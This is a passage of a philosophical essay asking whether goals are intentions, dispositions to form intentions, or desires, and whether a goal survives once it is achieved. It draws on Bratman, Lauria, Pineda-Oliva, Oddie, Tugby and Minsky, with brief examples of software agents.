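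Susan seems perfectly rational, but she violates a pair of plausible norms. The first, which Goldstein calls Agglomeration, requires someone who intends A and intends B to intend A and B together. The second, Noncontradiction, forbids intending something and also intending its opposite. Susan intends each of the twenty visits, so Agglomeration requires her to intend all of them together. Since she also intends to skip one, she would then violate Noncontradiction. The case resembles the preface paradox about belief, in which a historian has carefully checked every claim in her book but admits in the preface that at least one is probably false.

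The suggestion that someone only intends to try is less plausible for Susan than for the player, since she has worked out the means to each visit. Goldstein also imagines that Susan learns that her intentions can't all succeed. It would be strange if this discovery alone meant that she no longer intended anything and was only trying. Most people with full diaries probably believe that their own plans won't all succeed.

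Goldstein's solution is that intentions come in degrees, which should obey the laws of probability. How strongly an agent intends something depends on how strongly she is disposed to do it, to look for ways to do it, and not to reconsider it. She intends it outright if the degree is high enough. Suppose exactly one of Susan's twenty visits will fall through, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each visit then has a 95 per cent chance of taking place, but there is no chance that all twenty will. If her degrees of intention match these probabilities, she intends each visit to degree 0.95 and all twenty together to degree 0.

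The same laws give a different result for the video game. The degrees of intention for two outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1, so if the player intends both hits equally, he intends each to a degree of at most 0.5. That hardly seems enough for an intention. Degrees of intention therefore let us say that Susan intends each visit, but not that the player intends to hit target 1, although he is clearly aiming at it.

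### Intended results and side effects

Goals resemble intentions in that neither includes foreseen side effects. Bratman imagines that he intends to run a marathon and believes that running it will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't intend to wear them down, so he doesn't look for ways to do it or keep track of their condition to guide his running. But he does intend to get to the track by nine o'clock, though only as a means to running the race, so he works out how to get there on time.

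If the sneakers were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran, we would probably say that he wore them down intentionally. Bratman suggests that we say this because we use "intentionally" partly to mark what people are responsible for, and we hold people responsible for more than they intend. His suggestion also fits the man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern.

Watching a result isn't enough to make it intended either. As Bratman notes, a runner might watch the wear on his sneakers to measure how far he has run, without intending to wear them down.

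A side effect can even be necessary for something else the agent intends. In a case Núñez takes from Broome, a doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with a dose of morphine that she knows will kill the patient. She also intends to admit somebody new, but the hospital is full, and she believes she can do this only by killing an existing patient. Yet she need not intend to kill anyone, because she believes the morphine will kill a patient anyway. Killing is not one of her goals either. If the patient unexpectedly survived, she would have to either give up the admission or form an intention to kill, which she doesn't have now.

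### Aims that outlast plans

A woman who aims to stay fit might intend to run a marathon in May, to train on Tuesdays and to buy new shoes. Her aim explains why she formed these intentions, and it seems not to be just one more of them. If the organisers cancel the marathon, she gives up her intention to run it and looks for another race. If she runs it, she has carried out that intention, but she has not finished staying fit. The aim also leaves open what she should do on any particular day, so it rules out few other plans. She can also aim to succeed in a demanding job, and she need not resolve the conflict between the two aims until she decides what to do in a given week.

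Bratman talks about goals in a similar way when he describes the ability to plan as a "universal means" that is useful for goals of very different sorts. This suggests that a goal is something a plan is *for*. A goal could still be a very general intention. The encyclopedia recognises intentions that concern a general practice, such as regularly going home, rather than a single occasion. The aim of staying fit can be called an intention of this sort. But until the woman forms more specific intentions, this aim plays little of the role that distinguishes intentions from desires on Bratman's theory.

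Some goals don't seem to involve plans. David Charles (1989), in a chapter also called *Intention*, describes as common sense the view that very young children and some animals act intentionally but lack intentions. A baby who crawls across the room towards a biscuit clearly has a goal. Bratman leaves open whether an adult who reaches up and intentionally catches an unexpected ball has any intention.

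To cover these cases, "goal" has to mean something weaker than "intention". A goal must be able to guide what the agent does, but she need not plan on achieving it, and she can rationally have goals that she knows she can't achieve together. To cover aims like staying fit, the word must also mean something that lasts longer than an intention and can lead the agent to form new intentions after she carries out or abandons the old ones. If goals are simply intentions, though, the messenger's goal ended when she saw that her door was shut, and the guard still has a goal only because he intends to shut his door again if it opens.

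## Goals as dispositions to form intentions

A goal could be a disposition to form intentions, which would outlast particular intentions and lead an agent to form new ones. On the dispositional definition, an agent has G as a goal if believing that G does not hold, and that it could bring G about, would tend to make it form an intention to do so. The guard has the goal that his door be shut because he would tend to form an intention to shut it if he believed that it was open and that he could shut it. The messenger would form no such intention, so she doesn't have that goal. On this definition, they differ even on a calm day, when neither has anything to do.

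### The parts of the definition

A disposition has a trigger and a manifestation, which is what happens when the trigger occurs. For a goal, the trigger is a pair of beliefs, which need not be true. If the guard hears a bang and wrongly concludes that his door has blown open, he will form an intention to shut it and keep that intention until he gets there and sees his mistake.

Because the trigger mentions G, two contents that sound alike can differ in whether they count as goals under the definition. The messenger wouldn't go back if the wind opened her door, but she might well go back if she learnt that the latch had never caught. So she doesn't have the goal that the door be shut, but she may still have the goal of having shut it once.

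The requirement that the agent believe it could bring G about doesn't exclude idle wishes. Someone who hates the heat would form an intention to cool the weather if he came to believe that he could, so the definition makes cooler weather one of his goals. We could instead require the agent to believe already that it could do something about G if necessary. This would exclude cooler weather for almost everyone and still include the guard's goal, since he believes he could do something about his door. But this version doesn't exactly match ordinary usage either, because a prisoner who has come to think escape impossible would no longer have the goal of escaping, even if she would start planning as soon as she heard of a tunnel.

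The disposition manifests as an intention, which the agent may never carry out. A guard who has locked himself in the cellar can still intend to shut the door upstairs, and he will start looking for a way out.

"Tend" allows for exceptions and degrees. Perhaps the guard would form the intention on 95 out of 100 occasions when he believed his door was open, and the messenger on only the 5 when snow was blowing in. The strength of a goal in this sense differs from the strength of the resulting intention, since someone who rarely bothers to shut a door may be determined once she decides to.

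Finally, something about the agent has to explain why it has the disposition. A glass is fragile because of its internal structure, which philosophers call the ground, or causal base, of its fragility. The ground of the guard's disposition might be his memory of his orders and his willingness to follow them. The definition doesn't specify what the ground must be, so a guard and a company can have the same goal even though their internal structures have very little in common.

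### The motivational view of desire

The definition resembles the motivational view of desire. According to Lauria and Deonna, most philosophers since Hume have assumed this view and few have defended it in detail. One defence is Pineda-Oliva's *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (2021), which starts from Robert Stalnaker's version. In that version, someone who desires something is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. If Nora wants tea and believes it is in the cupboard, she is disposed to go to the cupboard, even if the tea is in the pantry. Pineda-Oliva adds that perceptions and memories can guide her as well as beliefs, and that only those about where to find tea or how to get it have to be accurate.

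His main argument for the view relies on the death of desire principle. Someone who wants to speak to her boss about a pay rise stops wanting to once she knows she has done it. If her desire consisted in the conversation's appearing good to her, it ought to continue, since the conversation may look just as good afterwards. On the motivational view, Pineda-Oliva argues, we should expect the desire to end, because nobody is disposed to bring about what they believe is already so. (One could reply that the disposition has only gone dormant, as it does when she is asleep.)

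Some defenders of the evaluative view answer that a desire represents its object in a special "mode" of goodness, rather than representing it *as* good. Pineda-Oliva argues that if this mode is a causal role, it has to include the desire's moving people to act and ceasing when they think they have succeeded, and then the evaluative view is no longer a rival to the motivational one. If the mode is a feeling, the view has the same problem with sleepers as the appearance version.

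He also thinks that Radioman, whom a demon has caused to turn on every radio he can, really wants the radios on. Radioman seems strange because he has no further purpose, but people do many things for their own sake, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes. If the demon had instead made him seek out noise, he would turn on radios, open windows and sing, and nobody would hesitate to say he wanted noise. When he says he detests turning radios on, he is like a drug addict who wishes he didn't want the drug.

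The comparison with noise is persuasive, but it changes the case. A man who finds one way after another to make a room noisy has settled on an outcome and is looking for ways to achieve it. The original Radioman need not do either. On the dispositional definition, turning radios on is not Radioman's goal if seeing one simply makes his hand go out, but it is if seeing one leads him to form an intention, so that he would look for the plug and put off leaving the house. Parfit's addict, who plans for his injection, has a goal for the same reason.

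The definition also excludes habits. Pineda-Oliva has paced up and down while on the telephone since childhood, and when the phone rings he gets up and starts walking. He distinguishes this habit from a desire because it always produces the same behaviour in response to the same stimulus. A simpler reason it isn't a goal is that the ringing doesn't lead him to form an intention to pace.

The motivational view and the dispositional definition are compatible, since the first is about desires and the second is about goals. Pineda-Oliva himself distinguishes likings from the desires they give rise to. After someone has eaten the chocolate she wanted, she no longer desires any, but she still loves chocolate. He concludes that loving chocolate is a disposition to form desires and not itself a desire. Similarly, on the dispositional definition, the goal of staying fit is a disposition to form intentions,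 such as the intention to train on Tuesday, and need not itself be an intention.

### Masks, finks and mimics

A definition that depends on what an agent would do in other circumstances is open to objections that philosophers first raised against definitions of fragility and similar dispositions. Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that these objections apply equally to theories of goals. From the 1940s, writers such as Arturo Rosenblueth and Ernest Nagel tried to explain goals in terms of behaviour that is plastic and persistent. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances. A falcon chasing its prey behaves in both ways, and so does a heat-seeking missile.

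These theories have trouble explaining goals that are not achieved. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its behaviour leads to no outcome, and would look the same if the cat were hoping for a bird. The obvious remedy is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were different. On this account, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared.

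But suppose that the cat's owner would offer it some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though catching a mouse is the cat's goal now. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink. C. B. Martin's original example was a wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

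Finks are a problem for the dispositional definition too. A man who is trying to stay sober might turn down drinks every day, yet despair and give up if he learnt that last night's dessert had contained rum. Believing that he had failed would not lead him to form an intention to get sober again, although staying sober is plainly his goal today. David Lewis's remedy is to consider only what would happen if the ground of the disposition stayed in place. If the man kept whatever now makes him turn down drinks, learning about the rum would presumably lead him to form that intention.

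Lewis's remedy does not help with masks, also called antidotes, which leave a disposition's ground in place but stop the disposition from manifesting. A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. Tugby's example for goals is a bird of prey that only ever wounds its prey because unusual shadows disorientate it. The bird has the goal of killing its prey even though it would never do so.

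The dispositional definition fits this bird better than the cat's counterfactual would, because the shadows spoil the bird's attack but not its intention (if birds have intentions). But other things can mask an intention. The player in Bratman's linked video games believes he hasn't yet hit target 1 and that he could, so the trigger is present. On Bratman's view he still doesn't intend to hit it, because he knows he can't hit both targets. If he were playing only one game, he would intend to hit its target, so we can say the second game masks his disposition to form that intention. This would explain how hitting target 1 can be his goal although he never intends it, which was awkward for the view that goals are intentions.

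In other cases the counterfactual is true but the disposition is missing. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. If anyone struck it, a man nearby who hates the noise would tear it apart. This is a mimic of fragility, and a goal can have a mimic too. If an officer is watching the messenger and would order her to shut her door whenever it opened, she would form an intention to shut it when it opened. That doesn't make having the door shut her goal now.

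The case of Lois in the museum is similar. If she believed that a dinosaur was about to eat her, she would form an intention to avoid it, so the definition seems to give her a goal that she doesn't have. But she would form that intention only as a means of staying alive, as the messenger would form hers only because of the order. Neither woman is already in a state that concerns the door or dinosaurs. The definition could therefore also require the ground of the disposition to be a state of the agent that concerns G itself. Scheffler's cat is a harder case, because it would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it likes cream for its own sake. Perhaps getting cream is a standing goal of the cat's that has nothing to do with why it is crouching there.

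Adding "provided that nothing interferes" to the definition is not enough, because we would also have to say what counts as an interference. Tugby points out that a list of possible interferences would never end. If we instead define an interference as anything that prevents the outcome, we have said only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of every outcome. He also mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that a thing has a disposition if it would manifest that disposition in a suitable proportion of cases. This fits the guard's 95 occasions out of 100, but we would still have to specify which proportion is suitable.

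Tugby recommends exploring the view that a system's goal-directedness is a real property, perhaps an irreducible disposition, that explains why the counterfactuals are true when they are. He doesn't claim to have proved that every counterfactual analysis fails. The dispositional definition is compatible with his view if we treat facts about what the agent would intend as evidence of its goal, rather than as what having the goal consists in. The definition is then less informative, because working out what an agent would do no longer settles what its goals are. Tugby admits that his proposal may have trouble with goals that are impossible to achieve. These are less of a problem if a goal is a disposition to form intentions, since an amateur mathematician who believes she can square the circle can intend to do so.

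### Whether the guard already has an intention

The guard's disposition may itself be an intention, in which case the dispositional definition adds nothing to the view that goals are intentions. Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, assumes that an intention is whatever state plays the role of an intention, and argues that a certain cluster of dispositions plays it. Someone with these dispositions treats an end as a settled goal, keeping track of progress and adjusting what she does. She also looks for means and rules out conflicting ends, as on Bratman's theory. In Núñez's example, he has these dispositions towards meeting his friends for beers on Friday. He will send some emails, and he won't remind one friend about a debt in case it discourages him from coming. Núñez concludes that he intends that they all meet, even though he can't control whether his friends come.

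An intention of this kind can persist when the agent has nothing left to do. In another of Núñez's examples, a general orders his troops to march south the next day and is certain they will obey. By the afternoon he has no further steps to take, but if his lieutenant asked, he would say he still intends them to march south. It would also be irrational for him to plan to cut their provisions if he believed this would stop the march.

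The guard on a calm day is in much the same position as the general. He keeps an eye on the door, refuses to let anyone prop it open, and would shut it if it opened. By Núñez's argument, he already intends the door to be shut. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a theory of how AI systems could act on their own initiative, defines intentions in a way that allows for this. Each intention has a level of activation and a condition for how long it should remain in force. An intention with zero activation is dormant but still belongs to the agent's standing commitments. On this theory, the guard could have a dormant intention and wouldn't need a separate disposition to form one.

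This objection seems right for the guard, whose disposition adds only that he would form the more specific intention to shut the door *now* if it opened. But the video game player and the woman who aims both to stay fit and to succeed in a demanding job have goals without the whole cluster, because neither of them rules out ends that conflict. They are disposed to form intentions that they don't already have, so the two layers coincide only in some cases.

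Núñez's account may also be circular, because the first disposition in his cluster is that the end is a settled *goal*. If intending involves having a goal, and having a goal is being disposed to intend, we have explained each in terms of the other. We can avoid this by replacing the word "goal" in his account with his own description of what a goal involves, which is roughly a disposition to compare a representation of the end with the actual state of the world and adjust one's behaviour accordingly. But an agent with this disposition already seems to have a goal in one good sense of the word, even before we ask whether it intends anything.

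### Machines and intentions

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room cools to 18. On the dispositional definition, it has the goal of keeping the room warm only if it forms intentions. If we reserve "intention" for what human planners have, thermostats, cats and crawling babies have no goals, but only because of how we use the word. If we call any state that sets off corrective behaviour an intention, a disposition to intend is just a disposition to act, and the thermostat has a goal, but so does Radioman when his hand goes out by itself.

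We can avoid both results by treating Núñez's cluster as a standard that agents can meet to different degrees. A thermostat barely meets it, since it has only one means and no other ends to rule out. General Motors meets it well if its board adopts a sales target and its departments then look for ways to reach it and reject plans that would undermine it.

Some software also comes close. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an agent, built by Park and colleagues (2023), whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent's planning module received this goal along with a summary of important events from its memory, and the agent also considered its goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. *AI Wellbeing* treats the agent's behaviour as part of a disposition to act in ways that would tend to make the party a success. The agent arguably also forms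 intentions in Núñez's sense, since it has the party as an end to plan around.

Anyone who doubts that such a program has intentions may also doubt that it has beliefs, and under the definition a pair of beliefs triggers the intention. *AI Wellbeing* notes that many philosophers who explain mental states as dispositions think we cannot specify the dispositions involved in belief without mentioning desire, or those involved in desire without mentioning belief. On their view, we have to work out a machine's beliefs and goals together, rather than finding out its beliefs first and then using the definition to identify its goals.

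### What might ground the disposition

Describing the inner state that produces these dispositions would help with both machines and mimics. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky offers such a description in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He considers an agent called Builder, which stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it whenever someone knocks it down. A ball rolling down a slope also seems to try to get around obstacles, so persistence is not enough for a goal. Minsky thinks we should make sure that Builder contains something like an image or description of a tower before we agree that it wants one. He uses the term "difference-engine" for a mechanism that contains a description of an outcome and persists until that outcome is achieved.

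*Intentions and Goals*, from Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*, explains how a difference engine works. It is a simplified version of the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. At each step it compares descriptions of the present and desired situations and lists the differences. It picks the most serious one and applies a technique for reducing differences of that kind. If this makes things worse, it goes back and tries another technique. For example, Joan is in Boston and wants to present a proposal in New York tomorrow. She is 200 miles away and hasn't finished her presentation, and removing each of these differences becomes a subgoal. Walking would take too long, so she considers flying, and then chooses the train because she can work on it.

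A difference-engine has something corresponding to each part of the dispositional definition. Detecting a difference puts it in a state like the belief that G does not hold, and adopting a subgoal is something like forming an intention. Its stored description and techniques are the ground of the disposition. This also explains why the messenger's obedience to the officer only mimics the disposition, since before the order comes she has no active process that compares the door with a description of a shut one.

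On a calm day, though, the guard's difference-engine has no difference to reduce. Minsky interprets having a goal as having a difference-engine that is *actively* working to remove differences, so the guard would have no goal until the door opens. In *Intentions and Goals*, a student suggests that the goal is only the description and that the engine does the wanting. Minsky replies that a description becomes an active goal when a process is running that changes conditions until they fit it. This allows for inactive goals, and the guard's could be one if his engine keeps checking the door when there are no differences left to remove.

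Tugby objects to explaining goals by inner representations because it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have such representations. Minsky allows a description to consist of a single property, so perhaps the thermostat's setting is enough. But in *Intentions* he reports d'Alembert's discovery that one can perfectly predict a rolling ball's path by describing the ball as a difference-engine that reduces its own energy, and he concludes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. This is difficult to reconcile with the test he applies to Builder. The ball contains no description of the bottom of the slope, so by that test it only behaves like a difference-engine.

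Minsky acknowledges that a difference-engine can't by itself plan several steps ahead, so it won't take a short-term loss for a larger gain later. It also needs a list of differences, which is hard to draw up for some goals. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, suggests that intelligent agents have goal-models, which are the same kind of thing as their models of the world, except that they represent how the agents want the world to be. He contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow" because they score every possible state of the world, usually by a few simple features. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but she may have no meaningful way to score how far a given cathedral falls short. She keeps moving towards her ideal, as a rocket keeps correcting its course without calculating how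 bad it would be to miss in each direction.

Ngo thinks this kind of steering works best close to the goal. A schoolboy who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so he has to choose between whole plans according to how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests people make such choices partly to maintain an identity, such as being successful or being a good person. If so, an identity leads people to adopt new goals, roughly as a goal leads them to form new intentions.

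He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and says that he doesn't know what a world-model is, so he has named the ground more than explained it. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* clarifies the contrast with utility functions by comparing a program's source code with a table of its outputs. Programs with different code can produce the same table. Similarly, while the officer watches, the guard and the messenger would both intend to shut an open door, but for different reasons.

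Another commenter describes decision transformers, which suggest that the ground need not be permanent. Such a system learns from records of many games to predict how players act. If someone tells it to assume that the player eventually wins, and uses its predictions as moves, it plays fairly well. It has no utility function or reward function, and it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Winning can be its goal only while that assumption is in place, because nothing else in the system favours winning over losing.

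## Whether a goal survives its achievement

The messenger stops intending to shut her door once she sees it is shut, but this doesn't settle whether a shut door is still her goal. If having a goal involves wanting its content, the answer depends on whether people can want what they believe they already have. According to the death of desire principle, they can't, so an agent who notices she has succeeded no longer has the goal.

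### A principle with a long history

In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates argues that people desire only what they lack. To the objection that a strong man can want to be strong, he answers that such a man wants to *stay* strong, and so wants future strength, which he doesn't yet have. In *The Logic of the Liver*, a doctoral thesis on desire, Lauria finds versions of the same idea in Aquinas, Descartes, Locke, Hobbes and Sartre. Aquinas thought that we can desire a pleasant thing only as absent, just as we can remember a thing only as past. Hobbes thought that desire and love are the same, except that we use "desire" when the object is absent and "love" mostly when it is present.

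Most of these authors claim that nobody can desire what is already the case. Lauria points out that this is false taken literally. A desire ends when the person believes it has been satisfied, whether or not the belief is true. A tourist at Niagara Falls who thinks he is at the Victoria Falls can still want to see Niagara. A tourist who mistakes the Victoria Falls for Niagara will stop wanting to see Niagara, although he has never been there.

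The belief has to be that the thing is so or has been so, because a woman can want to go to Los Angeles while believing that she will go. She also has to be fairly confident. If Sam is waiting at the airport and thinks, without being sure, that Mary's plane hasn't crashed, he can still want it not to have crashed. With these qualifications, the principle is:

*If someone believes at a certain time, with enough confidence, that p is so or has been so, then she does not desire at that time that p.*

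Lauria thinks that breaking this principle is impossible, not just irrational. Suppose Sam is looking at Niagara Falls, knows where he is, and says he wants to see the falls. His belief that he is seeing them gives him no reason to think less of seeing them, so he isn't ignoring a reason, as irrational people often do. Lauria concludes that Sam has misdescribed his state of mind, and perhaps wants to keep looking. Intentions follow a similar rule, except that an intention ends when the agent believes she has carried it out, whereas a desire ends no matter how its content came true.

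### Desire as what ought to be

In *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, Lauria (2017) argues that neither the evaluative view nor the motivational view can explain the principle. Evaluations often continue after a person learns that their objects are real, and some require that belief. For example, nobody can be happy that Mary is on their side without believing that she is. Lauria considers it ad hoc to reply that desire is a special evaluation that ends when the person believes she has what she desires, because nothing about goodness explains why this evaluation should end when others don't.

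The motivational view, which identifies a desire with a disposition to act, looks more promising but faces a possible counterexample. Desdemona can't be disposed to marry Othello if she knows that she has already married him, apparently because people are disposed to bring about only what they think they could bring about. Lauria tests this explanation by imagining that Othello has just drunk a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. Othello thinks he could go back and drink that same drink, and he may be disposed to do so. Yet Lauria finds it implausible that he still desires to drink it, since he believes he just has. If Lauria is right, a disposition to act can outlast a desire, so the two can't be the same.

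We may not have firm intuitions about what a would-be time traveller wants, but a more ordinary case raises the same problem. Even while the guard can see that his door is shut, he is disposed to shut it if he believes it is open. A disposition doesn't disappear when nothing triggers it. So if desires are dispositions, we should expect someone who gets what she wants to stop acting on her desire, but not necessarily to stop having it.

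Lauria also argues that the motivational view is wrong about what satisfies a desire. Romeo wants to see Juliet and could write to her to arrange a meeting, but before he does, he runs into her by chance in Venice. He has what he wanted without having acted to get it, whereas a disposition to act seems to be satisfied only by an action. This objection is less persuasive, because a defender of the motivational view can say that Romeo is disposed to bring about a meeting and that any meeting satisfies his desire.

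On Lauria's own view, which he calls deontic because it concerns norms, to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. This is the "ought" in "cancer ought not to exist", which doesn't require anyone to do anything. A man who wants rain doesn't need a belief about what ought to happen. He thinks only of rain, but he thinks of it *as* what ought to be, much as someone who remembers a storm thinks of it *as* past.

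Lauria then argues that norms end when they are met. Suppose Sam ought to answer a question now. Once he has answered it, he no longer ought to. So nothing can be both a fact and something that still ought to come about. To believe something is to represent it as a fact, and to desire it is to represent it as what ought to be, so nobody can believe and desire the same thing at once.

The last step needs some defence, because people sometimes hold conflicting attitudes. Self-deceived people, for example, may believe something and also believe its opposite. Lauria replies that their conflict is between two contents, whereas a desire and a belief with the same content conflict in how they represent it. He compares this second kind of conflict to that of someone who has evidence both that an event has happened and that it is still to come. She may not know what to think, but it is hard to imagine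 her believing both.

### Rules that outlast obedience

Pineda-Oliva accepts the death of desire principle but thinks it defeats the deontic view along with the evaluative one. A rule against smoking in class doesn't lapse whenever nobody is smoking. In general, whether a norm stands doesn't depend on how often, if ever, people have obeyed it. Even a rule that one must answer a certain question may still stand after somebody has answered it. So a person can see that something is the case and still regard it as what ought to be.

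Lauria anticipates cases like this. He accepts that some people respect others and are still supposed to, and that his own desire to treat people with respect seems compatible with believing that he already does. He claims only that desires and norms match, so if a desire appears to survive its satisfaction, a corresponding norm does too. Pineda-Oliva replies that norms of this kind are not exceptional, and that the desire to treat people with respect is not a counterexample to the principle because, like the desire for a long and healthy life, it takes a long time to satisfy. A healthy woman of forty who wants such a life is on the way to getting it but hasn't got it yet.

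Lauria's claim that desires and norms match fits the guard and the messenger well. If their employer orders the messenger to shut a door, the order lapses when she obeys it. If he orders the guard to keep a door shut, the order stands all night, even if there is no wind. The orders differ in this way because one concerns a single act and the other a whole period. Someone who thinks that desires are dispositions, or appearances of goodness, can use the same explanation, so the principle gives Lauria's view less of an advantage than he thinks. Pineda-Oliva takes the principle to favour the motivational view, but the guard remains disposed to shut his door after he succeeds.

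### Wanting what one already has

Oddie denies that the principle holds for every desire. He imagines Héloise, who doesn't know whether God exists but strongly prefers that he should. Anselm's ontological argument, which is meant to prove God's existence by reasoning alone, convinces her, and her hope turns to deep satisfaction. Later she reads Epicurus's argument that the evil in the world rules God out, decides that the first argument was a sham, and ends up frustrated. Oddie thinks that one desire lasts throughout, since she always prefers a universe with God in it, whatever she believes about his existence.

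Oddie calls this lasting preference a thin desire. A person has a prospective desire when she has a thin desire and is unsure whether what she prefers is or will be the case. Once Héloise is convinced that God exists, a satisfied desire with the same preference replaces her prospective one. For Oddie, a desire is satisfied when the person believes she has what she wants, and fulfilled when she really has it. If Epicurus was right, Héloise's desire was satisfied for a while but never fulfilled.

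Oddie offers a good reason to think that something survives. Some people are delighted to get what they wanted, while others lose interest the moment they have it and feel let down. If every desire ended on success, this difference would be hard to describe. He also quotes a haiku by Bashō: "Even in Kyoto— / hearing the cuckoo's cry— / I long for Kyoto". But he admits that the haiku may be striking because we assume that nobody can long for what they have.

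Pineda-Oliva objects that prospective desires end on success only because Oddie has defined them as involving uncertainty, whereas an explanation of the principle should come from the nature of desire. He also denies that desires are preferences, because someone who has to choose between two things she dislikes can prefer one without desiring it. This is a good objection to calling every preference a desire, but it doesn't show that Héloise's attitude is only a preference, since she longs for God to exist.

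Even if Oddie is right about Héloise, it doesn't follow that goals survive success. God's existence was never one of her goals, because she couldn't do anything about it. Oddie says prospective desires are the ones that can lead to action, when the person also has beliefs about what she can bring about. These desires are the most like goals, and on his account they end when the person becomes certain of success.

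Aversions seem to be another exception. As Hobbes noticed, we use "aversion", like "desire", when the object is absent. A woman who can't bear wasps has her aversion even when there are none around. If an aversion to being stung is a desire not to be stung, she wants something that she believes is already so. Descartes's account of desire suggests a reply. He thought that desire always concerns the future, and that it includes wanting to avoid an evil that may yet occur. The woman knows that no wasp is stinging her now, but she wants none to sting her later. Once the afternoon is over, she can be relieved that she wasn't stung, but it would be odd for her still to want not to have been stung then.

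Heathwood's case is harder to dismiss. A man has left his dirty car out in the rain. When someone suggests he must wish it were in the garage, he says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will clean it. Lauria gives Socrates' answer, that the man wants his car to *stay* where it is. The man would be disappointed if it vanished an instant later, even though it had been where he wanted it for that instant. Lauria admits that Heathwood could explain the disappointment too, because the man might still want the car to be there after it had gone, and claims only that critics of the principle now have more to prove.

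### Former goals

These disputes about desire leave several ways to answer the original puzzle. Its three claims were that (a) to have a goal is to be set on bringing something about, (b) no one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds, and (c) an achieved goal is still the agent's goal. The simplest answer is to give up (c) and say that an achieved goal is no longer a goal, just as a demolished house is no longer a house. An old street directory may list five houses although the council has since demolished two. Similarly, someone can count three goals for the year although she has achieved two and has only one left.

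The idea that a goal ends once it is achieved works well for goals that an agent can achieve only once. Lauria and Deonna give the example of wanting to climb Mount Etna, a desire that ends as soon as one has done it. The climber might later want to climb it again, but if she only wanted to climb it once, nobody would say afterwards that she still has that goal.

"Achieved goal" has to mean a former goal whose content came true, though, and not just any former goal, because a man who gave up halfway also used to have the goal of climbing Etna. The messenger who walks away from a door whose latch never caught stopped having her goal when she came to believe that the door was shut, but she hasn't achieved it and would be wrong to think she had.

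The case is less clear when she learns about the latch. She turns round at once, without reconsidering whether the door is worth shutting. If her goal had really ended, she has acquired a new one surprisingly easily. Perhaps this is explained by a wider goal she had all along, such as doing what her employer asks. But if she was shutting the door for no further purpose, it is more natural to say that she still had the goal and had wrongly thought she was finished with it.

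The guard is also a problem for this answer. He has shut his door, so his goal of shutting it is over, just as the messenger's is. To distinguish them, we have to say the guard has a further goal, that the door stay shut, which he hasn't yet achieved.

### Dormant goals

We could instead keep (c) and reword (a), so that to have a goal is to be disposed to become set on something. The guard's goal then survives his success, just as a glass stays fragile while nobody drops it, but the messenger's goal that the door be shut ends when he succeeds. On this view, success removes the occasion for acting on a goal, but the goal itself remains if the agent is still disposed to become set on the same thing.

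Maria Alvarez, another contributor to the collection that Lauria and Deonna edited, argues that a desire, unlike fragility, has to show itself at some point. A glass can be fragile without ever showing it, but we wouldn't say that someone wants a holiday if she never thinks about holidays, looks forward to one or considers taking one. If the same is true of goals, nobody can have a goal that is always dormant. The guard meets this condition because he has already shut the door once, and he may also glance at it from time to time.

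This answer best explains the case of the messenger who is wrong about the latch. She has kept the goal of having shut the door once, so learning about the latch triggers a disposition she already had, and she doesn't need to make a new decision.

The dispositional definition gives a stranger result for once-only goals. Suppose that a week after her climb, the climber learns that her guide had stopped short of the summit in the fog, and she books another flight to Sicily. By this definition, all that week she had the goal of having climbed Etna. She would have had it even if she had reached the summit, since she would still have been disposed to go back if she came to believe she hadn't reached it. This disposition might last for years and then fade as her knees got worse, so the goal would end at a time unrelated to her success. Similarly, a doctor of fifty might still have the goal of passing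 her first-year exams, because she would retake them if the university discovered that she had failed.

Perhaps we can accept this if we call such goals dormant. But then a person has a very large number of goals, and most of them are useless for predicting what she will do. The guard's dormant goal is more useful because the wind could easily blow his door open. But once the climber has reached the summit, it will always be true that she has, so only a mistaken belief could lead her to act on that goal again.

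### Goals with times in them

Socrates' answer to the strong man suggests looking more closely at what an agent wants. The messenger wants the door shut at some moment before she leaves, whereas the guard wants it shut at every moment until dawn. We can then accept (a) and (b) and still say that the guard has a goal on a calm night, because he won't have achieved it until dawn.

The wording of a goal can hide this difference. Oddie imagines Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 American election. She would no longer want to *become* the first female president, since nobody can do that twice. But she could say of *being* the first female president, "I am now the thing I most want to be". Becoming president happens once, like climbing Etna, but someone who is already president can want to go on being president.

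A desire for something to continue may be a new desire that replaces the old one at the moment of success, though perhaps not always. People seem to want more salted peanuts the more they eat, and *The Logic of the Liver* suggests that Mary, who is eating them, may have a series of desires, each for some more peanuts. If she had a single desire throughout, its content would have to be that she eat peanuts at one moment, and at the next, and so on, which is implausible.

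*On Desire 2018. Part 28* (2018), a blog post replying to Lauria, objects that it would be odd if Sam's desire to see Niagara Falls vanished when he saw them and was replaced by a desire to continue seeing them. If his desire vanished, he might reach the lookout, see the falls and immediately ask Mary where to go for lunch. The post argues that Sam has one desire, which we call "wanting to see the falls" before he arrives and "wanting to continue seeing them" once he is there.

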